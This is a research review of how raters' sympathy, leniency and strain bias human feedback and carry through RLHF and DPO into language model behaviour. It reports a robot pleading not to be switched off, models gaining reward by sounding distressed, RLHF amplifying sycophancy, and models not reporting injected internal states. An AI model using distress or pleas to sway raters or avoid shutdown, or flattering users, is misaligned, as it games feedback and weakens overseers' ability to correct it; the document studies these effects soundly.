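The nearest recent evidence comes from academic peer review. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026) examines about 124,000 reviews for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and compares the human reviewers with an AI rater whose model and instructions stayed the same. The human reviewers changed how much weight they gave to complex vocabulary over time, but only for features of writing that had become much easier to produce. The AI rater continued to reward those features. An automated judge calibrated to people's scores can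 therefore keep applying a standard that people have since abandoned.

The paper's evidence cannot show whether reviewers deliberately adjusted to writing becoming easier to produce or their tastes changed. The reviewers also judged papers by many different authors, while a chatbot's raters may see the same system improve from one version to the next. The study makes it plausible that raters' standards drift as fluent text becomes common, but it does not measure whether raters become stricter with a model because that model has improved.

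## Sympathy for agents that look cute, hurt or distressed

Feedback may also depend on how an agent looks or what it seems to feel. People might go easier on a robot with big eyes, or on a chatbot that calls itself a failure, than on a plainer agent that makes the same mistakes. The chatbot's remark is a *distress display*, meaning output or behaviour that people read as suffering, fear or sadness, whether or not the agent feels anything. A direct test would have people train a learning agent, vary only its looks or its distress display, and measure whether the feedback and the agent's learning changed. No published experiment appears to have done all of this. Two small studies of cute robots come closest. Research on distress is less directly relevant because it mostly measures other things, such as whether people will switch off a robot that asks to stay on.

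### Do people go easier on a cute robot?

Bartneck, Reichenbach and Carpenter (2006), in *Use of Praise and Punishment in Human-Robot Collaborative Teams*, asked 12 students to play a picture game with five partners in turn, a human, a computer and three robots. The robots were Sony's robot dog AIBO, a very humanlike android called PKD, and Tron-X, a humanoid with visible machinery. The student and the partner each named or counted the objects in a picture, and the screen showed whether their answers were right. The student could then give the partner plus points for a right answer or minus points for a wrong one. Each partner got 20% of the answers wrong in one trial and 40% in another.

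When partners made few mistakes, students punished AIBO less often than the computer (p = 0.020) or the human (p = 0.039). The screen marked every wrong answer, so this leniency did not come from misjudging AIBO's work. Some said they found it "very cute" and did not want to punish it. In the trials with more mistakes, students did not clearly favour AIBO.

These differences could easily be due to chance. The overall test for differences in how often students punished their partners was not significant (p = 0.090). Five partners make ten pairs, and a standard correction for ten comparisons would require a p-value below 0.005. Neither result for AIBO meets that threshold. The robots also appeared only as photographs, and just one student believed that a real robot was playing.

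Even if the difference is real, sympathy may not explain it. Bartneck and colleagues suspect that students expected little of a robot dog. If so, the students were applying a lower standard, much as people did with the "bad" virtual dogs. The students' estimates of how often they had punished did not differ between partners. If they treated AIBO more gently, they seem not to have noticed, so asking raters whether they feel sorry for an agent may not reveal whether they are being lenient.

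*The carrot and the stick* (2008), a follow-up by the same researchers, again found that participants praised AIBO more than a human partner, but this time they punished both equally. Like reluctance to punish, extra praise can mislead a learning algorithm.

Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, varied only a robot's face. The robot had to pick up a soft toy and put it in the right place. A tablet on the robot showed either a cute face, with large eyes in the middle, or a plain one, with small eyes higher up. Fourteen people watched four recorded attempts by each version, two successful and two not, and pressed "p" for positive or "n" for negative feedback as they watched. They rated the cute face 4.0 out of 5 for cuteness and the plain face 2.79.

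The ratio of positive to negative feedback averaged 2.65 for the cute robot and 1.71 for the plain one. Ratios of that size correspond to 73% and 63% positive feedback. The p-value of 0.061 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but it comes from a one-tailed test, which tests for a difference only in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.12. Eggers and colleagues say in their results that they cannot confidently claim an effect, but they conclude that cuteness does have one.

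Someone who presses "n" only once or twice can have a very high ratio, and in a group of 14 a few such people could account for much of the difference. The reported ratios also combine successful and failed attempts. If the extra praise went mostly to successes, people were more enthusiastic about good work rather than more lenient about bad work. The robot's gripper also broke during the study, and participants tended to give a higher overall rating to whichever robot they saw first.

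The participants seemed to sympathise with both robots. Many encouraged them, and one said that the robot "is trying his best". But neither robot was learning while the participants watched. Eggers and colleagues had told the participants that their feedback would be used later, so their role was closer to a rater's than a trainer's.

### Stochastic TAMER

Eggers and colleagues also changed TAMER, the algorithm that learns to predict a trainer's reward, to handle undeserved praise. Their version, *Stochastic TAMER*, scores the quality of each trainer's feedback. The score falls when the trainer praises an action that earns a poor reward in the task itself. If it drops below a threshold, the program randomly turns some of the trainer's praise into criticism, and it flips more praise the longer the score stays low.

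Suppose a lenient trainer praises 90% of good moves and 50% of bad ones and criticises the rest, with praise worth +1 and criticism −1. The average feedback then changes as follows:

| Share of praise flipped | Good move | Bad move | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.8 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 30% | +0.26 | −0.30 | −0.04 |

Without flipping, an agent that plans ahead can accumulate reward by repeating a loop of one good move and one bad one. With 30% of the praise flipped, each loop yields a slightly negative total reward. Flipping can also help an agent that compares only immediate rewards, because the average reward for bad moves falls below zero, which can prompt the agent to try something new.

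But the program has no way to distinguish deserved praise from undeserved praise, so it flips both. In the example, the gap between good and bad moves shrinks from 0.8 to 0.56, and the agent will need more feedback to tell them apart. If the trainer stays lenient, the program flips more and more praise. Once it flips more than about 44% of the praise, even good moves receive more criticism than praise. An agent that plans ahead might then try to end the task as soon as possible, even by failing.

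Eggers and colleagues tried the algorithm in Wumpus World, a small grid in which an agent must find treasure while avoiding holes and a monster. They set the share of positive feedback themselves. With 50% positive feedback, Stochastic TAMER earned more than ordinary TAMER overall and had a positive total by the sixth attempt. With about 67%, ordinary TAMER never scored above −18. Stochastic TAMER did, but it stayed below zero for all ten attempts. With ideal feedback, the two performed identically. Nobody has reported using the algorithm with lenient human trainers.

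A more basic weakness is that Stochastic TAMER needs a known task reward to identify undeserved praise. In Wumpus World, the program can check whether the agent has fallen into a hole, but a designer who has such a reward could train the agent on it directly. The program has no similar way to check whether a chatbot's reply is helpful, so it could not distinguish a generous rater from one who had noticed something good.

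### Robots that object, hope and fear

Unlike a cute face, a robot's distress may seem to be a reaction to how people treat it. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, had 85 people each spend ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot that helped them plan a week and then played a question-and-answer game with them. A voice over a loudspeaker then told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot responded, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared.

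Thirteen of the 43 people whose robot objected to being switched off left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. Those who did switch it off waited an average of 10.0 seconds if it had objected and 4.7 seconds if it had not. Some who left it on said that they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others said that they were surprised, wanted to see what it would do next, or feared doing something wrong.

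Horstmann and colleagues also varied whether the robot joked and talked about itself or kept strictly to the task. This made no clear difference to whether people left it on. People hesitated longest when the task-focused robot objected to being switched off, for 14.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.2 when the chatty one did. The researchers suspect that the emotional outburst clashed with the robot's earlier behaviour, so part of the delay may have been confusion rather than sympathy.

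This is good evidence that a spoken plea can change how some people treat a machine, but weak evidence about training, because participants lost nothing by leaving the robot on and did not have to misjudge anything to do so. Even then, 30 of the 43 people who heard the objection switched the robot off.

Emotional displays can make people work harder at teaching. In *Robots that express emotion elicit better human teaching* (Leyzberg, Avrunin and colleagues, 2011), people demonstrated dances to a robot. After each demonstration, the robot received an accuracy score, and the person chose whether to show the dance again. The researchers had fixed the robot's dancing and scores in advance and varied only how it spoke about the scores. People demonstrated the dances more often and more accurately when the robot's emotional remarks matched the scores than when they often did not match or when the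 robot sounded indifferent. The experiment did not measure praise or criticism, so it cannot show whether emotional robots receive kinder feedback, but it suggests that removing all emotional expression could make some people worse teachers.

The Delft University of Technology study by Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens (2023), in *The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning*, is closer to training with feedback. In it, 61 people taught a Nao robot the names of three colours. The person named a colour, the robot lit up its eyes, and the person told it whether the colour was right. For some participants, the robot expressed emotions based on its *temporal-difference error*, which measures how much better or worse things have turned out than it predicted:

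error = r + γQ(next) − Q(now)

Here r is the reward the robot has just received, and each Q is its estimate of the return from an action. The robot expressed joy, with a phrase such as "Hooray", when the error was above 0.2, and distress, with a phrase such as "O bother", when it was below −0.2. It expressed hope or fear when it predicted such errors before acting. A second group of participants met a robot that also named the colour it was hoping for or afraid of, and a third group met one that expressed no emotion.

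The robot's emotions made it seem more novel but made no clear difference to how quickly it learned or which colours people asked for. The experiment could not show whether softened feedback would have harmed learning, because the robot learned from the correct rewards the researchers had programmed for each colour, not from people's answers. Those answers always agreed with the programmed rewards, so nobody told a distressed robot that the wrong colour was right. Sympathy had little chance to change people's answers, since the right answer was obvious, they could say only yes or no, and the distress was mild. A rater scoring an essay of uncertain quality on a seven-point scale can be lenient much more easily.

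### Punishing a robot that seems to suffer

*Robot Abuse* (Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues, 2005) repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments with a robot as the pupil. Participants taught the robot pairs of words and gave it an electric shock after each mistake, adding 15 volts each time. As the voltage rose, the robot shook its arms harder, begged them to stop and said the shocks were hurting it. If a participant wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them to go on, up to three times.

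All 20 participants went up to the maximum 450 volts. In the version of Milgram's experiment that the researchers copied, which used an actor instead of a robot, 40% did. The participants showed compassion for the robot, but they always continued when the experimenter urged them to.

The result shows that sympathy does not always stop people from punishing. It is weaker evidence of how they would punish if they were free to choose, because the rules required a stronger shock after every mistake. Since everyone reached the maximum, the experiment could not detect smaller effects of sympathy. Every robot also pleaded, so there was no silent robot for comparison. A trainer at a keyboard usually has nobody insisting on punishment and can choose not to press the key.

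For *Punishable AI* (2020), Rossmy, Völkel and colleagues built a six-legged walking robot with legs that people could snap. They wanted a punishment with visible consequences because participants in earlier research had doubted that electric shocks really affected a robot. Participants believed they were teaching the robot to stay on a marked path, but it moved at random. When it stepped off the path, they had to punish it by scolding it in the first two trials, shining a torch at its light sensor in the next two, and breaking a leg in each of up to three more. The robot trembled when they shone the torch at it and when they broke a leg.

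Of the 20 participants, three stopped when they had to break the first leg, and the others carried on until the robot no longer worked. The researchers had excluded another person who hesitated three times before scolding the robot, so the results leave out the most reluctant participant. In interviews, 12 people expressed sympathy for the robot, and some specifically mentioned its trembling. The robot trembled for everyone, so the experiment cannot show how much difference the trembling made.

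Sympathy was only one reason for reluctance. Eleven people hesitated to break the legs because they did not want to destroy the robot, and eleven thought other ways of teaching were more promising. A trainer who avoids punishment for the second reason is making a judgment about teaching, which may be sensible.

Ten people in the experiment felt awkward scolding the robot, but only one felt awkward using the torch, which, as one participant noted, only required pressing a button. Trainers who punish by pressing a key may therefore feel less reluctant than these results suggest. Reluctance also seemed to fade with practice. Nervous laughter fell from 68% of participants in the first round of scolding to 21% in the second, and the average time people shone the torch rose from 7.7 seconds the first time to 12.5 the second. Raters who score hundreds of replies might get used to distress in the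 same way, though nobody seems to have tested this.

People also differ in how they treat robots. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela, 2018) compared 20 Twitter users who had posted abuse at one of two well-known robots with 20 who had posted other messages at them. On average, 15% of the abusive group's tweets were abusive, versus 3% of the other group's. Strait and colleagues also conclude from earlier research that people are generally unmoved by robots' pleas for sympathy. Most participants in Horstmann and colleagues' study fit this pattern, but 30% left the objecting robot on. In training, an average across all raters could therefore hide a strong effect of sympathy on a minority.

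People may be more willing to punish a robot that seems to feel nothing. In Lee, Ruijten and colleagues' *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (2021), a Nao robot admitted that it had not diverted a runaway trolley that was about to kill four people. Diverting it would have killed one person instead. In two online studies, people seemed more willing to punish the robot the less capacity for emotion they saw in it. In a laboratory study with a real robot, people did not want to blame or punish it. The results suggest that people may treat a robot on a screen more harshly than one in the room, although punishment here meant holding the robot to account for a moral wrong rather than correcting a learner.

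Looks also affect how people feel when someone else mistreats a robot. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, showed 201 people a video of a person abusing a spider-like, a two-legged or a humanoid robot. Viewers rated their own anger at an average of 3.04 for the spider, 4.19 for the two-legged robot and 4.12 for the humanoid. But the person in the spider video pulled off the robot's legs, while the other robots were kicked and shoved, so the robots' shapes may not account for the whole difference. Viewers also didn't have to give the robot feedback.

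### Language models that sound distressed

Language models have no face or body, but some produce text that sounds distressed. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave nine models tasks, including number puzzles with no solution, and rejected their answers over several turns. The rejections were often no harsher than "No, that's not right. Try again." Another language model scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10.

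Google's Gemma and Gemini models showed much more distress than the others. More than 70% of the eight-turn conversations with the largest Gemma model tested scored 5 or higher, compared with less than 1% for models outside the two families. Its average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. One reply that scored 6 included the words "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem."

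People report sympathy for language models in some settings. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, asked 968 people to support a language model that described realistic personal troubles. The participants said they felt empathy but often failed to express it, so their messages were a poor guide to how much they felt. However, their task was to be supportive, and the study did not ask them to judge the model's work.

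**No published study appears to have varied a language model's apparent distress and measured whether people rated it differently, corrected it less or were slower to switch it off.** Soligo and colleagues' scores came from another language model, so they don't show how human raters would respond. The claim that sympathy distorts language model training therefore rests on an analogy with robots, and even for robots the evidence about feedback comes from a few small studies.

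The effect could also run in the opposite direction from the one the analogy suggests. A rater who reads an apologetic wrong answer might feel sorry for the model and give it a higher score. Another might find the apologies irritating, or reasonably mark them down as unhelpful. In Soligo and colleagues' most extreme examples, the model gave up on the puzzle and wrote in broken capitals, and even a sympathetic rater could penalise that.

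### An error or a moral concern?

Whether such sympathy counts as a bias depends on what the score is for. Suppose a model gets a sum wrong and adds that it is ashamed. The answer deserves 2 out of 7, but a sympathetic rater gives it 4. If the score is meant to measure how good the answer is, the extra two points are an error, and the people who later rely on the model's sums will be worse off.

People who think AI systems have no feelings have a further reason to call this a mistake. In their ethics statement, Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens stress that robots do not feel anything in the way biological agents do, and that their robot's emotions were simulated. If the same is true of language models, the rater in the example gave up accuracy without sparing anyone suffering.

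Others think the concern may be warranted. Soligo and colleagues point to a growing body of research suggesting that the welfare of AI systems could matter morally. They argue that if distress-like output reflects real internal states, reducing it could become a moral duty. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 201 people who had watched videos of robot abuse what they thought of it. Some dismissed the matter because they saw robots as just machines, while others supported legal protection if robots become sentient.

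Some participants objected to the abuse without claiming that the robot could suffer. They thought that cruelty to a robot reflects badly on the person or makes cruelty to people more likely. In Bartneck and Keijsers's *The morality of abusing a robot* (2020), people who watched video clips judged abusing a robot to be about as wrong as abusing a human in the same way. Such objections apply much more to insults and gratuitous harm than to a low score for a wrong sum.

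Even if the distress is real, a higher score is a poor way to respond to it. It does nothing about the conversation that caused the distress, and the developer sees only a 4 and can't tell that the rater noticed anything troubling. It may also reward the model for sounding distressed. If the rater could score the answer honestly and report the concern separately, the developer could look into the cause and change the procedure, for example by no longer rejecting answers to puzzles that have no solution.

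A separate report would not be enough if the feedback itself caused the harm. If a robot could feel pain, electric shocks would hurt it, and the remedy would be to teach it in another way. It is less obvious that a number in a computer program could cause harm. But the theory that Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens used for their robot treats joy and distress as positive and negative temporal-difference errors. They do not take the theory literally. If it were literally true, any reward lower than expected would be distressing.

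Even then, lenient feedback would spare the agent only for a while. Suppose a trainer always gives +1 and no further rewards follow. The agent comes to expect +1, its prediction error falls to zero, and the joy disappears. If the trainer then gives a neutral 0, the error is −1, the same as for an agent that expected 0 and received a punishment of −1. On this theory, the agent is hurt by disappointment, which a generous trainer makes more likely.

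The moral argument does not support leniency based on cuteness. Large eyes on a tablet are not evidence that a robot can suffer, and a plain robot running the same program would deserve the same concern.

Displays of distress may be better evidence than looks, but they can also mislead. Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies, which reduced the share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%. Their measurements suggest that the training also suppressed the model's internal signs of negative emotion, but they warn that in more capable models, removing the display without addressing its cause may not be enough. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes language models that did not report pain states researchers had injected into them. A rater who relied on what these models wrote would have had no reason to worry about them, whether or not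 the injected states involved suffering.

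## How a rater's habit passes through preference-based fine-tuning

A rater's extra points change a language model only if their effect lasts through two training steps. First a reward model learns from the raters' judgments, and then the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The first step removes the effect of some kinds of generosity, but the second can greatly amplify the effect of others.

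### Generosity that cancels out

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind the method, describes a real comparison in which a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources, and this reply was preferred.

If the rater had been a point too generous to both replies, the result would have been the same, because equal bonuses cancel in a comparison. This holds even if some raters are more generous than others, since each comparison comes from a single rater.

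Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove something stronger. A bonus can vary from prompt to prompt without affecting the comparisons or the policy that training aims for, as long as every reply to the same prompt gets the same bonus. The ideal policy is:

π(y | x) = π_start(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A bonus of f(x) for every reply multiplies both the top of the fraction and Z(x) by e^(f(x)/β), so the bonus cancels out. Raters can therefore rate replies to grieving users more kindly than replies to programmers without changing what the model learns to say to either group.

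### Generosity that survives

The reply about Ramaphosa was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious than the other. The reward model is trained on which reply the rater chose, without the reason for the choice. If raters tend to choose cautious replies for their tone, the model will score caution higher even where it adds nothing.

The same happens with a warm tone or a display of distress. If a rater adds a bonus b to warm replies and only reply A is warm, the difference in scores becomes r_A − r_B + b. A reward model that fits the rater's choices well will add b to the score of warm replies, as if warmth were part of their quality. If both replies are warm, the bonus cancels, so the reward model can learn the habit only from comparisons in which only one reply has the feature.

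DPO, which adjusts the language model without a separate reward model, has the same weakness. Rafailov and colleagues show that it aims for the same optimal policy as RLHF with a reward model does, so if raters favour a kind of response in their comparisons, DPO directly trains the model to make that kind of response more likely.

Raters' choices seem to depend heavily on a few recognisable features. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) developed a method for finding such features in preference data. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, they report that a small number of features account for most of the preference signal across seven datasets. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, gives the example of a reply in several paragraphs with headers. These results suggest that a bonus for one feature could make up a noticeable part of what a reward model learns,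 but they do not show how much of the signal is bias, since a preference for headers may be reasonable.

### Why ratings and thumbs are more exposed

When a rater scores one reply at a time, there is no second reply to cancel the rater's generosity. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a standard formula for ratings of summaries from 1 to 5:

log [P(score is c + 1) / P(score is c)] = quality − strictness of the rater − difficulty of the criterion − threshold between c and c + 1

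A single high score could mean that the summary is good or that the rater is lenient, because the formula depends only on the difference between the summary's quality and the rater's strictness.

A thumbs up or down is the simplest case, with a single threshold. Suppose a typical user gives an average reply a thumbs up half the time. A user whose strictness is one point lower will approve the same reply 73% of the time, and one whose strictness is one point higher will approve it 27% of the time.

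This matters little if both kinds of user see every kind of reply equally often. But suppose lenient users rate an old model and strict users rate a new one whose replies are one point better. The old model gets a thumbs up for 73% of its replies and the new one for 50%. If the new model also writes longer replies, a reward model trained on these ratings may learn to penalise length. If each user had instead compared the two models' replies to the same prompt, the new model would have won 73% of the time.

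Splitting raters by topic is less dangerous. If lenient raters score all the poems and strict raters score all the computer code, each group's habit shifts the scores of all replies to a given prompt by roughly the same amount. By Rafailov and colleagues' result, this shift should cancel out when the language model is trained. In practice, one reward model learns from both topics, so it might associate the higher scores with a poetic style and reward that style in other replies too.

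*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) discusses both strictness and *centrality*, a tendency to rate near the middle of the scale, which makes good and bad replies look more alike. The paper notes that AI developers rarely treat human judgments as measurements with systematic errors. Estimating each rater's overall strictness would not catch a rater who is lenient only towards replies that sound distressed, and that leniency distorts both ratings and comparisons.

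### A hypothetical bonus for distress

Nobody has measured how much raters favour replies in which the model sounds distressed, so the figures here are hypothetical. If raters add 0.5 points to any such reply, they will choose it over an equally good ordinary one 62% of the time instead of 50%.

Suppose also that 1% of the starting model's replies show distress. Under the ideal policy, the odds of a distressed reply are e^(0.5/β) times what they were at the start:

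| Penalty weight β | Odds of distress multiplied by | Share of replies showing distress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 60% |

Neither weight is unusual. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising posts.

The penalty explains why the two results are so far apart. Raising the share of distressed replies from 1% to 60% increases the average score by about 0.29 points. The penalty for that change is 0.21 points with β at 0.1, which is less than the gain, but 1.05 points with β at 0.5, which is more.

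The example assumes that distressed and ordinary replies are otherwise equally good, that every rater gives the same bonus on every prompt, and that the reward model learns this bonus exactly. It also assumes that training reaches the ideal policy, though real training usually stops short of it.

The result depends heavily on these assumptions. If only a fifth of the judgments come from raters who give the bonus, distressed replies win 52.4% of the even comparisons, and with β at 0.1 the share of replies showing distress rises to 2.6% rather than 60%. If distressed replies are also half a point worse than ordinary ones, the bonus only cancels the difference, and their share stays at 1%. If they are a full point worse, training makes them rarer despite the bonus. The danger is therefore greatest when showing distress barely lowers the quality of a reply, as with a short apology at the end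 of a good answer.

Such a habit could be hard to spot in the data. If the starting model wrote both replies in each of 10,000 comparisons, only about 198 would pair a distressed reply with an ordinary one, so the habit would barely affect overall statistics such as how often raters agree. With so few examples, the reward model could also fail to learn the bonus or learn one that is too large.

### How human feedback amplifies sycophancy

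*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the same two steps for raters who favour replies that agree with the user. These raters are being kind to the user rather than to the model, but the mathematics applies to any feature that a reply either has or lacks, including a display of distress.

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Some of the starting model's replies agree with it, and the rest correct it. Let p be the share that agree. Let m_agree be the average of e^(r/β) among the agreeing replies, and m_correct the average among the correcting ones. Under the ideal policy:

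change in the share that agree = p(1 − p)(m_agree − m_correct) / Z

Agreement therefore increases exactly when m_agree is larger than m_correct. The same formula applies to the distress example. With β at 0.1 and ordinary replies scoring zero, the averages are 148.4 for distressed replies and 1 for ordinary ones, and Z is 2.47. The share of distressed replies rises by 0.01 × 0.99 × 147.4 / 2.47 = 0.59, from 1% to 60%.

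The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is effectively protected. But this protection also depends on the penalty, since the share in the distress example rose greatly despite starting at 1%.

When the penalty is strong enough to keep the model close to where it started, the condition becomes simpler. Agreement increases if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues then work out when raters' choices create this reward gap. For every pairing of an agreeing reply with a correcting one, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply:

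log [P(agreeing reply wins) / P(correcting reply wins)]

They then average over all such pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula correctly describes the raters' choices, this average equals the reward gap, so agreeing replies receive a higher reward exactly when the average is positive.

If the formula does not fit the raters perfectly, a small positive average may not guarantee a reward gap in favour of agreement. Suppose the real and predicted win probabilities all lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are wrong by 2 percentage points on average. An average above 0.22 is then enough to guarantee the gap. Raters would reach that level if, for every pair, they chose the agreeing reply in about 56% of comparisons.

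Winning most comparisons does not guarantee a higher average reward. Suppose nine tenths of the agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, while the remaining tenth beat it only 1% of the time. Agreeing replies win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so their average reward is lower than the correction's.

Strong optimisation can also reverse the result, because it favours rare replies with very high scores. Suppose half the starting replies agree with the user and score 1. The other half correct the user, and 99% of them score 0 while 1% are excellent and score 3. The agreeing replies have the higher average, and with β at 0.5, agreement rises from 50% to 60%. With stronger optimisation, at a β of 0.1, almost all replies are excellent corrections and agreement nearly disappears. If the rare high scorers were agreeing replies,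 stronger optimisation would make sycophancy worse. An auditor therefore cannot predict how a heavily optimised model will behave from the average bias alone.

#### Tests on reward models

To see how common reward gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" A language model answered each question 64 times with instructions to support the user and 64 times with instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the replies.

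Replies that corrected the user had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%. The share was similar for all three reward models, even though the largest was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

The researchers then tested *best-of-N* selection, in which a language model writes N replies and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger N selects more strongly for a high score. As N grew, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often where the reward had favoured agreement, and less often where it had favoured correction. The researchers also found that a language model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

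The best-of-N result supports the link between the reward gap and behaviour, but the design partly determined the outcome because the researchers used the same reward model to sort the prompts and to choose the replies, although a different language model wrote the replies in the second step. The experiments did not measure raters' choices, so they cannot show that rater bias created the gaps. Shapira and colleagues note that replies written under the two instructions may have differed in style as well as in agreement. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a preference for an encouraging tone. The researchers also did not control for length.

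#### Why raters might favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer replies that feel supportive or save the user from embarrassment. Raters may also share the user's mistake, in which case the agreeing reply looks correct to them.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that feedback will produce more sycophancy when the person who writes the prompt also judges the replies. Anthropic's crowdworkers did both jobs in the work that Bai and colleagues describe. A separate rater would be less likely to share the prompt writer's mistakes, but might still favour a supportive reply out of kindness.

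### When the rater is under strain

How raters feel could also change their choices. Metz and colleagues include a person's exhaustion in their framework for describing feedback. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk examine what might happen when raters work under sustained distress. They offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but report no measured effect.

They replace the usual fixed score for a reply with one that depends on the rater's state, s:

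P(A preferred to B in state s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A | s) − r(B | s)))

If a morning of disturbing material adds 0.6 points to the score of a comforting reply that would otherwise tie with a practical one, strained raters choose the comforting reply 65% of the time. This matches the 15-point shift in the paper's illustration, which raised a reply's overall share of wins from 50% to 53%.

Averaging does not remove such a shift if strain usually favours the same kind of reply, even if the raters never meet.

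Raters who share an employer, a schedule and the same upsetting material may also shift together. This does not make the average shift any larger, but it makes the data less informative than the number of raters suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with the following formula:

effective number of raters = N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

N is the total number of raters, n is the number in each group, and ρ measures how similar judgments are within a group. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and ρ at 0.1, the data are only as informative as judgments from 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured ρ for people who compare language models' replies.

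A shift from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the difference between the two replies' rewards. Under the ideal policy, this multiplies the odds of the comforting reply over the practical one by 1.3 if the penalty weight is 0.5, and by 3.3 if it is 0.1. Developers usually check a reward model by testing whether it predicts judgments they kept out of training, but this might not reveal the problem. If those judgments come from the same strained raters, a reward model that has learned their bias will look accurate.

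The evidence that strain is common comes mainly from content moderators and workers who label harmful material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest two ways it could affect comparisons. Workers might still be under strain when they move from those jobs to comparing responses, or the comparisons might involve conversations about abuse, violence or suicide. Public sources rarely show how companies assign this work, so it is unclear how often either happens.

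#### Predictions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained raters to favour replies that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions, mirror the user's emotions and delay practical advice. They make five predictions:

1. The longer raters work with distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation.
2. Affected models show this style most strongly on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on factual questions.
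3. Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
4. When users are distressed, affected models validate much more than they redirect users towards advice or help.
5. On borderline prompts, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, affected models offer support more often than a standard refusal.

Only the first prediction is about raters' choices, and testing it requires companies' private data. The others are about models' behaviour, which could have several explanations. A company might deliberately design a chatbot to comfort grieving users and answer factual questions plainly, and the second prediction would then hold even if no raters were strained. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge this and other explanations, including differences in training data and hidden instructions to the model.

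The direction of the effect is also uncertain. A tired rater might prefer a short practical reply because it takes less time to read.

#### The audit protocol

The audit tests publicly accessible models for the predicted style. It uses 200 prompts, 50 in each of four groups: trauma and grief, loneliness, neutral questions, and cases on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. Each model answers every prompt at least five times under a fixed set of background instructions, and then the auditors repeat the test without those instructions.

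Software then measures features such as how often a reply validates the user's feelings, how soon it does so, and how often it hedges. One measure compares validation with redirection:

(validating sentences + 1) / (redirecting sentences + 1)

A reply with five validating sentences and one that suggests seeing a counsellor scores 3, while a reply with two of each scores 1. For the emotional prompts, the auditors also collect human replies from peer-support forums for comparison. This comparison may hide part of the effect, because people on such forums often validate feelings strongly and give little advice.

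Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose first trying these measures on three versions of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available language model, saved at successive stages of training. The pilot would check whether the measures are reliable, rise and fall together as predicted, and distinguish emotional prompts from neutral ones. It could not show that human strain caused any difference. GPT-4o, another AI model, judged the new comparisons used to train Tulu, so the pilot would test whether an AI judge's emotional style can pass to the model it helps train.

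Records of raters' work would provide a more direct test. If strain changes raters' choices, those choices should drift during a session or after a run of upsetting prompts, even after accounting for changes in topic, model version and instructions. Stable choices would weaken the hypothesis, while drift would support it without proving that strain was the cause, since boredom or practice could also change raters' choices. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare ratings made under neutral and stressful conditions, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that such experiments would need ethical review because they could retraumatise participants.

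## What language models have learned from approval-giving raters and users

Among people who rate language models, the best-documented habit of approval is a preference for replies that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in comparisons that Anthropic's crowdworkers had made between pairs of replies. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 of these pairs on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the workers' choices from the labels:

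P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Each φ is +1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α measures how much that feature matters. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices that were not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

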